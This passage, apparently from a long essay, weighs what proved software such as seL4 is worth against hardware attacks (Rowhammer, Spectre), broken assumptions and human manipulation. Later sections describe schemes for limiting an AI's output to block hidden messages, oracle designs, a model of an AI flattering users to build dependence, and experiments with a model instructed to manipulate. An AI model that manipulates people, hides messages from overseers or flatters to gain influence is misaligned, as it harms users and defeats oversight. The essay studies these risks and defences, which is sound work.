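| Cloud intrusions (SecurityWeek) | 6% | 16% | Voice phishing 23%; email phishing 15% |
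| Microsoft's cases (Microsoft) | 18% (unpatched web systems) | Not given | 28% |

Pretexting is Verizon's term for deceiving someone in a live exchange with an invented story, as the thief does when he phones the help desk.

Exploited software is the most common route in the two largest collections, which is a good reason to work on securing software. In the financial sector, however, it led phishing by only two percentage points, and that comparison leaves out pretexting. In the cloud, voice phishing alone was almost four times as common as exploited software.

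The year-to-year changes are less reliable than the ranking. Verizon says it began collecting more data in bulk from major extortion and espionage campaigns. These campaigns often use one flaw against many organisations, so counting more of them could by itself raise the share for exploited software. Verizon also started counting pretexting as a separate way in. Without that change, the share for abused credentials would have fallen to 16% instead of 13%.

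The ranking of entry routes can also change within a year. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q1 2026* (2026) shows that, in the security firm's cases, phishing was the most common way for attackers to get in during the second quarter of 2025 but lost that position for the rest of the year.

The first steps listed in these tables are also only part of a break-in. Attackers abused credentials as the first step in 13% of the breaches Verizon studied, but at some stage in 39%. Attacks with several steps are therefore common, which is encouraging for anyone who can close only one route.

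Even perfect figures of this kind couldn't show whether thieves switch methods, because the shares always add up to 100%. If none of the intrusions through exploited software in Mandiant's cases had happened, and no thief had tried anything else, voice phishing's share would have risen from 11% to 16% (11 of the remaining 68 points) with no increase in phone calls. The high share of voice phishing in the cloud might likewise mean that attackers switched to the phone, or just that few of them found flaws they could use.

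Memory safety also removes only some of the software flaws behind these figures. The SAP flaw was an error in checking what users were allowed to do, and another of the three flaws that Mandiant saw exploited most often, in Oracle's business software, was an error in checking who the user was. Rust would not have prevented either. A proof might have, if its specification had required that only authorised users could upload files or run commands. In this respect, the comparison with memory safety understates the value of proof, because proof against a fuller specification could close routes that a memory-safe language leaves open.

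Memory safety still has much room to improve. Verizon found that 89% of organisations had software with memory-safety flaws that attackers were known to exploit. Organisations fully patched only 26% of all known exploited flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and typically took 43 days to do so. This supports Ammann's case against relying on patches.

### Attackers who changed their methods

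The best evidence that attackers switch targets comes from software itself. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is public. Browsers were a favourite target in 2021 and 2022, but after years of work to harden them, they accounted for less than 10% of zero-days in 2025. Over the same period, attackers turned to business software and network equipment, whose share reached a record 48%. The yearly total hardly improved. It was 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 seen since 2021.

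This is roughly what one would expect from attackers who take the easiest route. Browsers run untrusted code in a sandbox, which is meant to isolate it from the rest of the machine. All the sandbox escapes from 2025 that Charrier and colleagues analysed went through parts of the operating system or the hardware underneath, rather than a general flaw in the sandbox. Some attacks on phones also needed three or more flaws in a row.

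But a steady number of zero-days doesn't mean a steady amount of harm. If an attack needs three flaws where one used to be enough, it adds three to the count, though it reaches the same victim and takes the attacker more work. Charrier and colleagues also suspect that attackers have become better at hiding, so part of the fall in browser attacks may be due to more attacks going undetected. And business software might have drawn more attackers even if browsers had stayed easy to attack, because it gives access to so much data.

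Memory-safety errors still made up about 35% of the zero-days in 2025. In business software, attackers often injected commands instead, which can give them control of a machine with less effort than corrupting its memory. A company that eliminates only memory bugs is still exposed to command injection. By Chlipala's argument, a proof against a suitable specification could rule that out too. Charrier and colleagues also describe flaws in which the software behaves exactly as its designers intended but the design is insecure, and a proof that the code follows the design would not prevent these.

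Attackers change tools as well as targets. Verizon found that they now rely less on well-known hacking programs such as Cobalt Strike, which defenders have learned to detect, and more on the same remote-control software that a company's own technicians use. Such software appeared in complex break-ins 240% more often than a year earlier, while the use of traditional backdoors fell by 27%.

Deception shows a similar pattern. Email phishing started 22% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2022 and 6% in 2025. Kutscher credits better automated controls for the fall and says that attackers "pivoted" to the phone. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) also describes a move to calls and text messages, but attributes it to people becoming warier of email. In simulated attacks, the typical success rate was about 2% by phone or text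 (35 campaigns) and 1.4% by email (8,395 campaigns). Because there were so few phone and text campaigns, the gap may be partly chance.

The evidence for this shift is less clear than the two companies make it sound. Mandiant recently changed its categories to separate live conversation from mass email, which makes earlier years harder to compare. Phishing held steady at 16% in Verizon's much larger dataset, although Verizon's category includes some text messages. If email phishing had collapsed everywhere, Verizon's figure would probably have fallen too.

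These are all moves from one piece of software to another, or from one kind of deception to another. The bank has more reason to worry about thieves who give up on attacking its technology and deceive its staff instead, and there is one good example of this. Many companies now require a second login check, such as a code sent to the employee's phone, so a stolen password is no longer enough. The check worked as designed, so the gang UNC3944 deceived help desk staff into resetting it.

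The second check in this example may still have been worthwhile. A thief with 10,000 stolen passwords could once try them all automatically, but now he or an accomplice has to make a convincing phone call for each account. Some thieves will do this, but many presumably won't. Stolen credentials fell from 16% to 9% of the intrusions in Mandiant's data, which is consistent with this effect, though a change in share can't prove it for the reasons above.

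Thieves still have software flaws to exploit, so there is no comparable example of what they do when those run out. To measure how many would switch to other routes, researchers would need to follow similar companies for several years, some with proved software and some without, and count the thefts by every route. Companies that use the same help desk provider would make a good comparison, because any extra calls to the ones with proved software would be easier to notice.

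## Attacks on proved software through hardware, side channels and wrong assumptions

Thieves who give up on finding flaws in the bank's server can attack something the proof takes for granted, such as the memory chip, instead of manipulating someone by phone. Supporters and critics of proof agree that this is possible, but disagree about what a proof is worth once one of its assumptions fails. If one false assumption made a proof worthless, the bank would be wasting its money, because assumptions about physical machines are rarely exactly true. If a false assumption only limits what the proof is worth, the bank needs to know what those limits are.

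Hardware flaws are also the closest analogy to human weaknesses. Engineers kept proving software after they learned that attackers could flip bits in memory, so supporters of proving software first can argue that clerks who believe impostors are no reason to stop either.

### How reading memory can change it

Rowhammer works because the charge that stores each bit in a memory cell slowly leaks away. The computer refreshes every row of cells about every 32 milliseconds, but reading a row makes the cells in adjacent rows leak slightly faster. If a program reads the same row often enough between refreshes, a cell in an adjacent row can lose so much charge that its bit flips. The program only has to read its own memory, which any program is allowed to do.

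Taneja and Qureshi (2026), in *From Fleet to Lab*, report that flipping a bit in memory took about 140,000 readings of a single neighbouring row in 2014. By 2020, when chips were denser, about 4,800 readings of the row on each side were enough. An attacker has time for some 620,000 readings in one bank of memory between refreshes.

Manufacturers responded by making memory chips track a few heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* explains that an attacker who understands this mechanism can read memory in a pattern that it misses. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) tested 15 devices of DDR5, the current generation of memory, and flipped bits in all of them. They took full control of one ordinary computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds. Its memory came from the manufacturer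 SK Hynix, and Google is still investigating how far the attack applies to other hardware.

Graphics processors, which also run AI models, have their own memory. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports eight flipped bits on one NVIDIA workstation card, the A6000, and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. NVIDIA mainly advised switching on error correction, which stores extra bits with the data. On these cards it can probably repair one flipped bit in each 16 bytes and detect two, but three may go unnoticed.

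Error correction works well only while bit flips are rare. The *GPUHammer* attack caused about 16 flips per gigabyte. A gigabyte contains about 67 million groups of 16 bytes, so if the flips land at random, the chance that any two share a group is about 2 in a million. A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four models of NVIDIA workstation card. At the upper rate, about 1,000 groups in each gigabyte should contain two flips. In the small part of each card's memory that they tested, Lin and colleagues found 387 double flips and two triple flips.

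The GPUThor Rowhammer attack could still crash an NVIDIA A6000 GPU about once an hour with error correction switched on. It also gave an ordinary program privileges it should not have had. NVIDIA has since updated its advice, according to OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026).

Researchers demonstrated these attacks, so we know that the assumption about memory can fail, but not how often thieves make it fail. Thieves have little reason to use Rowhammer while ordinary software flaws are easier to exploit, so Rowhammer attacks could become more common if those flaws disappeared.

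A defence can fail even if every part is sound. Microsoft protects its Azure Cobalt 200 processor with a system called Sigries, which normally counts how often programs read the busiest memory rows. When it can no longer keep count, it refreshes the neighbours of randomly chosen rows. Each method is safe if a row starts with no readings against it, but Taneja and Qureshi found that after a switch between the two, a row may start with hundreds.

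Microsoft's engineers had noticed this problem for switches in one direction, and limited the unsafe time to an hour a year for each region of memory. That makes one refresh period in 8,760 unsafe, or one every 280 seconds. But 32 banks with eight regions each make 256 regions, so an attacker who targets them in turn reaches an unsafe period about every 1.1 seconds. Taneja and Qureshi calculate that Sigries would fail after about one second of such an attack, compared with 13 years for random refreshing alone. They had to estimate several settings that Microsoft has not published. If they are right, the mistake was in the logic of the design rather than the physics of the memory, and a proof about the combined design could have caught it.

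### What a processor does before it knows the answer

Spectre, which became public in January 2018, breaks a different assumption, that a step the program never takes leaves no trace. Suppose the login server looks up the letter at position `i` of a customer's name, but only if `i` is less than 8. A proof can establish that the program never reads past the end of the name. But if the value of `i` is slow to arrive, a modern processor predicts the result of the comparison, carries on, and discards the work if the prediction was wrong.

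If `i` is really 20, the processor may briefly read a byte of a password. The program never receives that byte, but the discarded work can change what is in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. The processor reads cached data faster than other data, so an attacker who times later reads may be able to work out the byte.

Murray and van Oorschot (2018) discuss nearly the same code in *BP*. Before 2018, somebody could have proved that this code affects only the parts of the cache that its own variables occupy. The theorem would have been true of a model in which processors don't guess, but false of many real processors. Adding guesses to the model would fix this, but researchers could still discover another such feature next year.

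### What the seL4 proofs cover

The microkernel seL4, which confined the attackers to one partition of the HACMS helicopter, is a good case for studying these failures because its developers publish their assumptions. They report having proved that about 10,000 lines of code do exactly what the specification requires. For some processors, they have also proved that the machine instructions match the C code, so users don't have to trust the compiler. Other proofs show that one program running on seL4 cannot change another's data, block its access to resources or learn its secrets without permission.

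Some proofs cover only certain versions of the seL4 kernel. The seL4 project reports that the firm Proofcraft has now proved one version correct on RISC-V, an open processor design. That version is for computers that run critical and less critical tasks side by side, for example in cars.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The main assumptions are these:

| What the proofs take for granted | What would break it |
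|---|---|
| The hardware works as the model predicts | Rowhammer, or a fault in the processor |
| About 340 lines of low-level Arm code are correct | An ordinary programming error |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | An ordinary programming error |
| Devices that write directly to memory behave properly | A network card that overwrites the kernel |
| The hardware model includes every route by which secrets can leak | A leak through timing |

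Only the proof about secrets relies on the last assumption, and the developers write of it, "We know this not to be the case." That proof covers leaks through data the kernel stores, but not leaks through timing.

A company that builds a system on seL4 has to check some of these assumptions itself. According to a discussion on the developers' mailing list, seL4 generally cannot stop devices from writing directly to memory. The company has to restrict such devices with a hardware unit, leave them out, or trust them and their drivers.

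The list has been a good guide to where the faults are. seL4's developers report that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since they finished that proof in 2009. Over the same period, they found small defects in every category of unproved code in the kernel. The developers are reporting on their own work, but the code is public, so others can look for defects too.

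In November 2012 researchers finished proving that seL4 could stop programs from passing information to each other through stored data. They warned that the proof might miss a part of the processor that the kernel neither read nor cleared. Murray and van Oorschot recount that within a month Anna Lyons found one, on the same type of processor that the proof covered. The proof was valid, but its hardware model was incomplete. The researchers then used a fuller model to check for other such parts, and they knew what to look for because they had already identified the assumption that could fail.

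Böhme (2024) is too harsh in saying, in *Guarantees in Security*, that Spectre violated seL4's guarantee of confidentiality, because the proof had excluded timing from the start. But many users probably expected the kernel to keep their secrets, and Spectre did defeat that expectation.

### Extending the proofs to timing

*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that the seL4 proofs did not model time, so they could not cover timing leaks. The developers had once thought a proof about timing leaks infeasible, because how long an instruction takes depends on details that chipmakers don't publish and want to be free to change.

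The researchers' solution avoids predicting those times. The kernel gives each program its own part of the larger caches. Before it hands the processor to another program, it resets everything in the processor core that the first program could have affected and waits until a fixed moment. Suppose the reset takes between 20 and 50 microseconds, depending on what the first program did. The second program could learn something from the delay if it started immediately afterwards, so the kernel always starts it after 60 microseconds, which makes the delay the same every time.

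*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) proves that this works for any kernel and processor that meet certain conditions. The proof doesn't depend on what each hidden feature of the processor does, as long as the kernel can reset the feature or divide it between programs. It can therefore cover attacks nobody has thought of yet, like Chlipala's argument about injected code.

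Working on the proof also exposed a flaw in an earlier defence. To hide traces in a shared cache, the kernel had read the same data at every switch, which was supposed to leave the cache in the same state each time. Buckley and colleagues realised that no sequence of ordinary reads can guarantee this without exact knowledge of how the processor chooses which old data to replace.

They also tested the defence on a RISC-V processor with a special reset instruction. When two programs shared one copy of the kernel, one could secretly send the other 9.6 thousandths of a bit per attempt. At that rate, sending a 128-bit key would take about 13,000 attempts, which is not many for a computer. With separate copies, the measured leak was 0.1 thousandths of a bit, indistinguishable from random error.

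This is still not a finished proof about seL4. Buckley and colleagues assumed a single-core processor and programs that never communicate with each other. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, adds that mainstream processors lack some of the features the kernel would need.

The original plan for connecting the new proof to the old ones also broke many of the old ones. It required the kernel's formal model to record every memory address the kernel might use. Many existing proofs relied on certain steps changing nothing, but those steps now changed the record. In the September talk *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) counted more than 685 remaining breakages, in addition to those the team had already repaired. More than eight years after Spectre became public, researchers had a good idea of how to close such leaks but had not completed a proof for the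 kernel.

Sison also describes a world-specification gap in seL4. Programmers rely on the reference manual's English explanation of what happens when a program makes a request to the kernel, but nobody has yet proved that the formal specification agrees with it. For example, a program that asks to receive a signal may have to wait while other programs run, and the existing proofs don't establish everything the manual leads programmers to expect when it resumes. Proofs for some kernel requests are almost complete.

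### Failures in other verified systems

Yang and colleagues (2011) ran random tests on the compiler CompCert and found no bugs in its verified part, so the proof seems to have worked. But CompCert relied on axioms, statements that its developers assumed without proof. Böhme reports that Kang and colleagues found a false axiom, which could make a compiled program give the wrong result.

Bognar and colleagues examined two designs, both with proofs of security, for small processors that isolate sensitive code from everything else on the chip. They found nine assumptions behind the proofs, such as that all components use keys of the same size, and showed how to attack the systems through each one. Böhme cites this as evidence that assumptions are targets. It is probably the most worrying case for supporters of proof, because it suggests that attackers can also use a list of assumptions as a guide.

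In other cases the theorem is true, but the specification leaves out something users need. Researchers proved that the method Bitcoin's users follow to agree on a shared record has two properties, safety and liveness. But those properties don't cover attacks in which dishonest participants vote more than once or someone splits the network into parts that can't communicate. Böhme notes that later researchers had to define further properties to deal with these attacks.

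Cryptographers have a long history of such surprises. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, two critics of how their field uses the term "provable security", have collected examples of incorrect proofs, unrealistic models, broken assumptions and inadequate definitions. Proof checkers are good at catching incorrect proofs, but they don't detect the other three problems. For example, RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can factor large numbers efficiently, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could.

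Böhme chose these examples to illustrate how guarantees fail, so they can't establish how often verified systems fail. But they suggest that someone assessing a verified system should spend more time on its assumptions and specification than on rereading a proof that a machine has already checked.

### What a proof is worth when an assumption fails

Murray and van Oorschot agree with Fetzer that a proof about a model can't by itself show that a real system is secure, but they still see several benefits. One is that a proof shows people where to concentrate their doubts. Gerwin Klein, one of seL4's developers, wrote that once its 7,500 lines of C were proved, the assumptions were the place left to attack.

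Writing a proof also helps because it requires people to examine the system closely. They often find flaws before they finish, such as the one in seL4's old cache defence, so even an unfinished proof can be useful.

But to make a proof possible, engineers may change the code or restrict how people can use it. The seL4 proof about secrets, for example, requires that devices can't interrupt the processor, so programs have to keep checking whether devices need attention. Dowling and Paterson added a message to WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, so that they could analyse the protocol with standard techniques. It wasn't clear to outsiders whether the message stopped a real attack or just made the proof easier.

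Murray and van Oorschot suggest comparing the changes needed for the proof with those needed to stop real attacks. In the bank's case, limiting the copying loop to eight bytes is needed for both. Letting only one customer log in at a time would make the proof easier, because simultaneous logins are harder to reason about, but it wouldn't stop a thief. Memory that resists Rowhammer would stop a thief, but the proof doesn't need it because it already assumes that memory works.

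A change made to allow a proof can create a new weakness. The seL4 researchers changed how the kernel shares out processor time so that they could prove no information leaks through stored data, and noted that the change might introduce leaks through timing.

Murray and van Oorschot expect a proof to keep some value even if one of its many assumptions turns out to be false, but they know of no way to measure how much.

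These Rowhammer attacks require the attacker to run a program on the login server's computer, so the proof is still useful against a thief who can only send messages over the network. The false assumption matters much more if the bank rents space on a computer that it shares with strangers.

Some false assumptions do make a proof worthless. The empty SP1 theorem established nothing about its instruction, whoever was attacking, because its assumptions contradicted each other. But that failure is very different from a memory chip misbehaving under certain conditions.

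### Whether a guarantee can ever be final

Böhme thinks people should assume that any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws, even if somebody has proved it secure. Whoever wrote the proof may not know every property the system needs, or may translate a property badly into formal language. The model may leave out something that happens at a lower level, and the tools that check the proof may contain bugs.

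He compares security claims to scientific theories, which one counterexample can refute but no number of successful tests can finally confirm. A counterexample can refute the broader claim that the real system is secure even if the theorem itself remains valid.

Böhme proposes that engineers keep attacking a system after proving it secure. If an attack succeeds, they should find and correct the property, assumption or part of the model that allowed it, then repair the system and prove it again. He wants to automate as much of this as possible. De Millo and colleagues thought program proofs lacked the scrutiny that mathematicians give each other's theorems. Böhme presents this process as an answer to them, because people would keep testing whether the theorem covers enough of the real system.

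This is roughly what happened with seL4, first when Lyons found a part of the processor that the kernel failed to clear, and then with timing. It also means Ammann goes too far if she expects verified software to end the contest between attackers and defenders, because attackers can still target the assumptions that the proofs rely on.

Fixing a bug removes one way in, while correcting a wrong assumption and repeating the proof can remove every attack that depended on it. Böhme argues that seL4's developers would have to define all the ways a processor's shortcuts can leak secrets. The work on timing could avoid the need for such a list by resetting or dividing up everything that programs share, but it shifts much of the burden to chipmakers, who have to provide the means to do so.

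### What the hardware analogy supports

On a pessimistic reading, hardware attacks show that proving software secure just sends attackers to the layer below. Known weaknesses can also go unfixed, and the people who prove a kernel correct usually can't redesign the memory chip. Researchers described Rowhammer in 2014, and it still worked on every DDR5 device that Marazzi and colleagues tested.

A proof's assumptions can show defenders what to work on next, and they are most useful when they are specific enough to test. The warning that seL4 might not clear part of the processor was useful because it described the weakness precisely. The assumption that the hardware works is less useful, because it covers everything that can go wrong in a chip, including Rowhammer. Nobody needed a proof to know that memory should keep its contents, and researchers discovered Rowhammer by experimenting on memory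 chips.

Engineers can make the assumption about memory more specific. Google helped develop a standard called PRAC, under which memory counts how often each row is read and raises an alert when the count gets too high. A proof could then assume only that bits don't flip until neighbouring rows have been read a certain number of times, a threshold engineers can measure. Current DDR5 systems don't support PRAC, and Taneja and Qureshi say that it slows a computer by about 8.4% even when nobody is attacking. The threshold could also fall again as chips become denser. Still, PRAC lets engineers defend memory without predicting every pattern an attacker might use.

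The strongest reason to think the software proof still has value is that an unproved server on the same chip has all the same hardware weaknesses and probably some software flaws as well. A Rowhammer attack also usually requires access to the machine and detailed knowledge of its memory, so the proof may make the thief's job harder. The bank would lose this advantage only if the proof's side effects, or the false confidence it created, did more harm than the flaws it removed would have done.

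The analogy therefore gives the bank a good reason to prove its server secure without waiting for perfect chips. It gives weaker support for treating the help desk the same way, because a phone call takes much less technical skill than Rowhammer and the thief doesn't need to run anything on the bank's computers. Engineers can also test how many readings a memory chip withstands before they install it, but nobody has a comparable measure of a clerk's resistance to persuasion.

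## Whether manipulation can be reduced to something provable

A proof that a system resists manipulation would need a formal definition of manipulation. In his 2012 post "Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?", Wei Dai argued that writing such a definition was about as hard as the hardest problem in AI safety. Dai had started the cryptographic library Crypto++ partly because he hoped better security would help people defend themselves against hostile superintelligent machines. He changed his mind because attackers seemed to have the advantage in every field of security except cryptography, and because manipulation made him doubt that even a perfect defence would be enough.

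Dai imagines living in an impregnable fortress. A hostile AI sends him an extremely convincing but wrong philosophical argument, and he gives up his own goals and adopts the AI's. Nobody has breached the walls, but it would be odd to call his property secure. The AI could do the same to one of his robot servants, which would then work for the AI while believing it still worked for him.

Specifying that nobody has subverted Dai is harder than specifying that a program makes no stray writes, because it requires comparing what he does with what he really wants, rather than just comparing memory addresses. He concluded that solving security in general was essentially the same problem as building a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals are reliably good for people. The bank has a small version of this problem. If Benjamin sends his savings to a new account, he may be buying a boat or obeying a fraudster,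 and the bank's records could be identical in both cases.

Dai repeated the argument in the 2024 exchange with Omohundro about formal rules for voting and markets. He added that cryptographers had needed decades to define concepts that seemed much simpler.

Researchers have defined manipulation, but their definitions support Dai. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish manipulation, which bypasses or weakens people's ability to reason, from rational persuasion, which gives them evidence they can examine. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) emphasises a hidden aim that the person has not agreed to, and lists other features, such as exploiting a weakness, that need not all be present. People labelling conversations can use such definitions, but a proof checker can't, because the definitions depend on what a person understood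 and would have accepted.

Akbulut and colleagues also had a language model look for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. It agreed with experts on 94.8% of clear examples, but with people on only 57.3% of a harder set, made up of replies that an earlier version had flagged. The harder set left out the obvious negatives, so the model would do better on ordinary conversations, but a specification has to settle the difficult cases too.

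In another forum discussion of Guaranteed Safe AI, a critic asked what specification would let an AI radically change his ideas without driving him insane. A supporter wanted to avoid the question by having very capable systems influence people's minds only through the agreed results of their work. For example, a robot might install solar panels and talk to people from a fixed script. He conceded that a malicious system could hide messages in irrelevant details of its engineering designs, and hoped to discourage this by penalising needless complexity. The critic pointed out that an AI can also manipulate people by leaving things out.

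Dai is probably right that nobody can define manipulation completely without knowing what people want, but defenders may not need a complete definition. Chlipala's argument rules out code injection without describing it, and a bank that caps customers' transfers at $1,000 a day limits a deceived customer's losses without having to detect the deception.

### Limiting how much an AI can say

One proposal is to limit how much information an AI can send, regardless of content. Christiano (2010), in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, imagined a brilliant genie who hates humanity and can speak only through a filter. If its owner asks it to prove a theorem, even a valid proof might contain a threat or a trick, so the filter checks the proof and reports only whether the genie found a valid one.

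The owner can still recover a proof by asking many such questions, each to a new genie. He asks whether there is a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until one succeeds. He then asks whether a proof of that length begins with 0, and does the same for each remaining digit. This gives him the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs, so no genie has chosen the wording. The process takes about two questions per digit, but Christiano knew of a method that could extract a proof a trillion digits long in about 80 questions.

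He later added that the scheme doesn't work at all. It relied on each genie answering honestly to avoid punishment, but he couldn't prove that a rational agent would answer this way. The filter still limits each genie to one bit, but a genie can use that bit to stay silent when the owner needs an answer.

Ammann proposes a similar limit in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She wants to prevent the AI from hiding messages in innocent-looking answers, which is called steganography. The AI would have to prove that its answer is the only correct one, or else decline. That leaves it two options, so each use conveys at most one bit. With *k* options, including refusal, it conveys at most log₂ *k* bits per use, or *n* × log₂ *k* bits over *n* uses. Ammann would accept several correct answers where uniqueness is too hard to prove, provided the information in the AI's choice has an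 upper limit.

Suppose the bank asks such an AI every working day for the best route for the vans that fill its cash machines. If the rules allow exactly one best route, the AI can only give that route or decline, so it can convey at most one bit a day, or 250 bits in a year of 250 working days. Five bits are enough for a letter, since 2⁵ = 32, so it could spell out a 50-letter message in a year. It would have to decline often, and the bank would probably notice. If the bank instead accepts any of 1,023 good routes, the AI has 1,024 options a day, including declining, and can convey 10 bits. It could then send 500 letters a year, and in a typical month it would not decline at all.

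The limit applies to the AI's choice, so the answer can be as long as the question requires. A correct answer can also do harm that nobody chose. Christiano's example is that almost all cures for cancer might also wipe out humanity. The specification would then have to exclude the cures that do.

### How many bits are safe

A commenter on Ammann's post challenged her to produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, like the delivery robot's model of how people walk. Another commenter suggested that she might assume people are safe from any message of fewer than *N* bits. If each answer from the AI gave them one bit, they would have to stop using it before the *N*th answer.

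The second commenter admitted that nobody knows a good value for *N*. *N* would also have to depend on time, because 1,000 hostile bits in a minute are more dangerous than 1,000 spread over a year. The delivery robot's designers have an easier task because they can measure how fast people run. To find *N*, researchers would have to know how people respond to the most persuasive short message possible, which might come from an AI cleverer than any they can test.

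The number of bits may also be the wrong thing to limit. If a bank clerk asks an AI whether to release a payment of $1 million, the one-bit answer could cost the bank the full amount, while a thousand bits about the weather might cost it nothing.

An AI can also send information through the timing of its answers. If it can choose which second to reply in over a period of 1,024 seconds, it can send another 10 bits, as many as through the choice of van routes. Christiano would give the genie ten minutes to answer and always report the result at exactly ten minutes, much as seL4's developers make the kernel wait until a fixed time. Power use can also leak information, as can research on the AI's internal workings if a researcher reads a message the AI has encoded there.

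Messages that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider designers who trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one AI for the first 5 bits of the answer and another for the last 5. The designers may have good reason to trust each of the 32 possible 5-bit messages, but there are 1,024 pairs, and the two AIs might cooperate to produce a dangerous one. Splitting the question this way is safe only if the designers can check and reward the first answer before they ask for the second.

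The biggest drawback is that few jobs have a unique answer that an AI can prove correct. The commenter who issued the challenge also asked what share of economically valuable work has such an answer. Ammann doesn't propose the method for chatbots, and it would do little for the help desk, since no AI can prove that the caller is Benjamin. The method also restricts only an AI that the bank runs, so a thief's AI can still phone the clerk and talk for as long as the clerk will listen.

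### Incentives, trust and limits on harm

An AI that gains nothing from influencing people has no reason to manipulate them. Armstrong and O'Rourke use this idea to design an AI that only answers questions and usually gets no reward. The operators switch it off before anyone reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, they hide the answer from everyone, wait to see what happens, and have an automatic system reward the AI for accuracy. The AI can earn a reward only when nobody reads the answer, so it should answer as if nobody will.

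This can make the AI's published answers wrong. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, a company would make a profit of 6 if the AI published no prediction. Publishing a prediction of 6 encourages investors and customers, and the profit rises to 7.8. They trained a small neural network on 26 fictional companies of this kind. Its errors fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. The design also needs questions whose answers a machine can mark later, and an AI whose only goal is the reward.

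Most AI systems are rewarded for answers that people read and like. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an AI that can only advise a person, who follows the advice some fraction of the time. In the main example, the AI can give a helpful answer or one that makes the person more dependent on it, perhaps through flattery. The flattering answer earns 0.1 less approval at first, but it moves the person 1% of the remaining way towards always following the advice. Someone who starts out never following the advice then gives 0.01 more approval in every later round. The AI values approval in each round at 95% of approval in the round before.

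In a session of 15 rounds, flattering the person in the first round gains the AI 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴), or about 0.097, which is less than it loses by flattering. A sixteenth round raises the gain to about 0.102, which exceeds the loss. If the sessions never end and the person's reliance doesn't fade, the AI does best to flatter for 64 rounds, until the person follows about 47% of its advice, and then stop.

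A limit checked only when the AI goes into service can't prevent this, because the AI's own messages change how much influence it has. Oberman proves that an enforced cap on the person's reliance limits how much control they can lose, and that short enough sessions, with the memory wiped in between, remove the incentive to flatter. Neither measure reverses harm already done. His theorems are about a deliberately simple model, and using them would require measuring figures such as the 1%. He also leaves out changes in what the person wants, which were Dai's concern.

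*Friend or Foe* (2025) instead limits harm by limiting what the AI sees. Suppose a hospital knows that 30% of its patients need a treatment, but not which ones or whether its AI is trustworthy. It tells the AI only about a trait that 10% of patients have. A helpful AI can then get needed treatment for at most 10% of all patients, and a hostile one can cause unneeded treatment for at most 10%. A rarer trait would reduce the possible harm and benefit equally. The guarantee depends on the hospital's prior knowledge. It can fail if between a third and two thirds of patients need treatment, and in one example a hostile AI gets 60% of patients treated.

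Another result applies to people who are hard to manipulate. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study an AI that knows a string of 0s and 1s and wants a person to guess as many 1s as possible, while the person wants to guess correctly. They prove that if the AI pursues its own aim as well as it can, its signals raise the person's expected number of correct guesses by at most half. Someone who would expect to get 10 right alone could expect at most 15 with the AI's signals. The model, a form of Bayesian persuasion, assumes that the person draws the correct conclusion from every signal. The theorem limits how much a selfish AI can help such a person, but doesn't show how much it could harm someone who reasons less reliably, such as a tired clerk.

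### What experiments on persuasion have found

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, divided imaginary money between two funds or chose between two invented food supplements. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest had a conversation of at least five exchanges with the model Gemini 3 Pro, which was secretly trying to persuade them. In half of these conversations the model had instructions to manipulate, and in the other half it had instructions not to deceive.

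In the policy experiments, 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate contained at least one of the eight tactics, compared with 8.8% from the other version. Yet the two often changed people's minds about equally well. Both did better than the cards on policy and finance. The effect was strongest in finance, where participants were also more willing to stake a small bonus on their choice. It was weakest in health, where the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening an existing preference.

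A model proven never to use any of these tactics might still have almost as much influence. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with fewer changes of mind, though speaking ill of other groups was correlated with more. These are only weak evidence about which tactics work, because they are correlations and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of comparisons.

Other experiments suggest that much of AI's persuasiveness comes from ordinary argument. A review by Akbulut and colleagues reports that Hackenburg and colleagues found that how rich in facts a model's replies were mattered more than the model's size or whether it tailored its message to the person. Lin and colleagues likewise found that AI persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Schoenegger and colleagues found that models could be more persuasive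 than people paid to persuade. A rule against lies and emotional pressure would still allow a selective but accurate case for a bad decision.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) compared a neutral AI agent with two that secretly promoted a particular option. The type of agent accounted for about 16% of the remaining variation in people's ratings of the best option in financial decisions, and about 9% in emotional decisions. One of the manipulative agents also had a set of psychological strategies, but its effects were almost the same as the other's.

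The evidence on phishing emails is more limited. The high click rate that Virtualization Review reported for AI-automated emails comes from an experiment by Heiding and colleagues with only 101 participants. Emails written by human experts were clicked equally often, which suggests AI makes skilled phishing cheaper rather than more convincing.

All these experiments measure average effects on volunteers with little at stake. None gives a value for *N* or an upper limit on what an attacker could persuade a bank clerk to do.

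### Logins that a deceived customer can't give away

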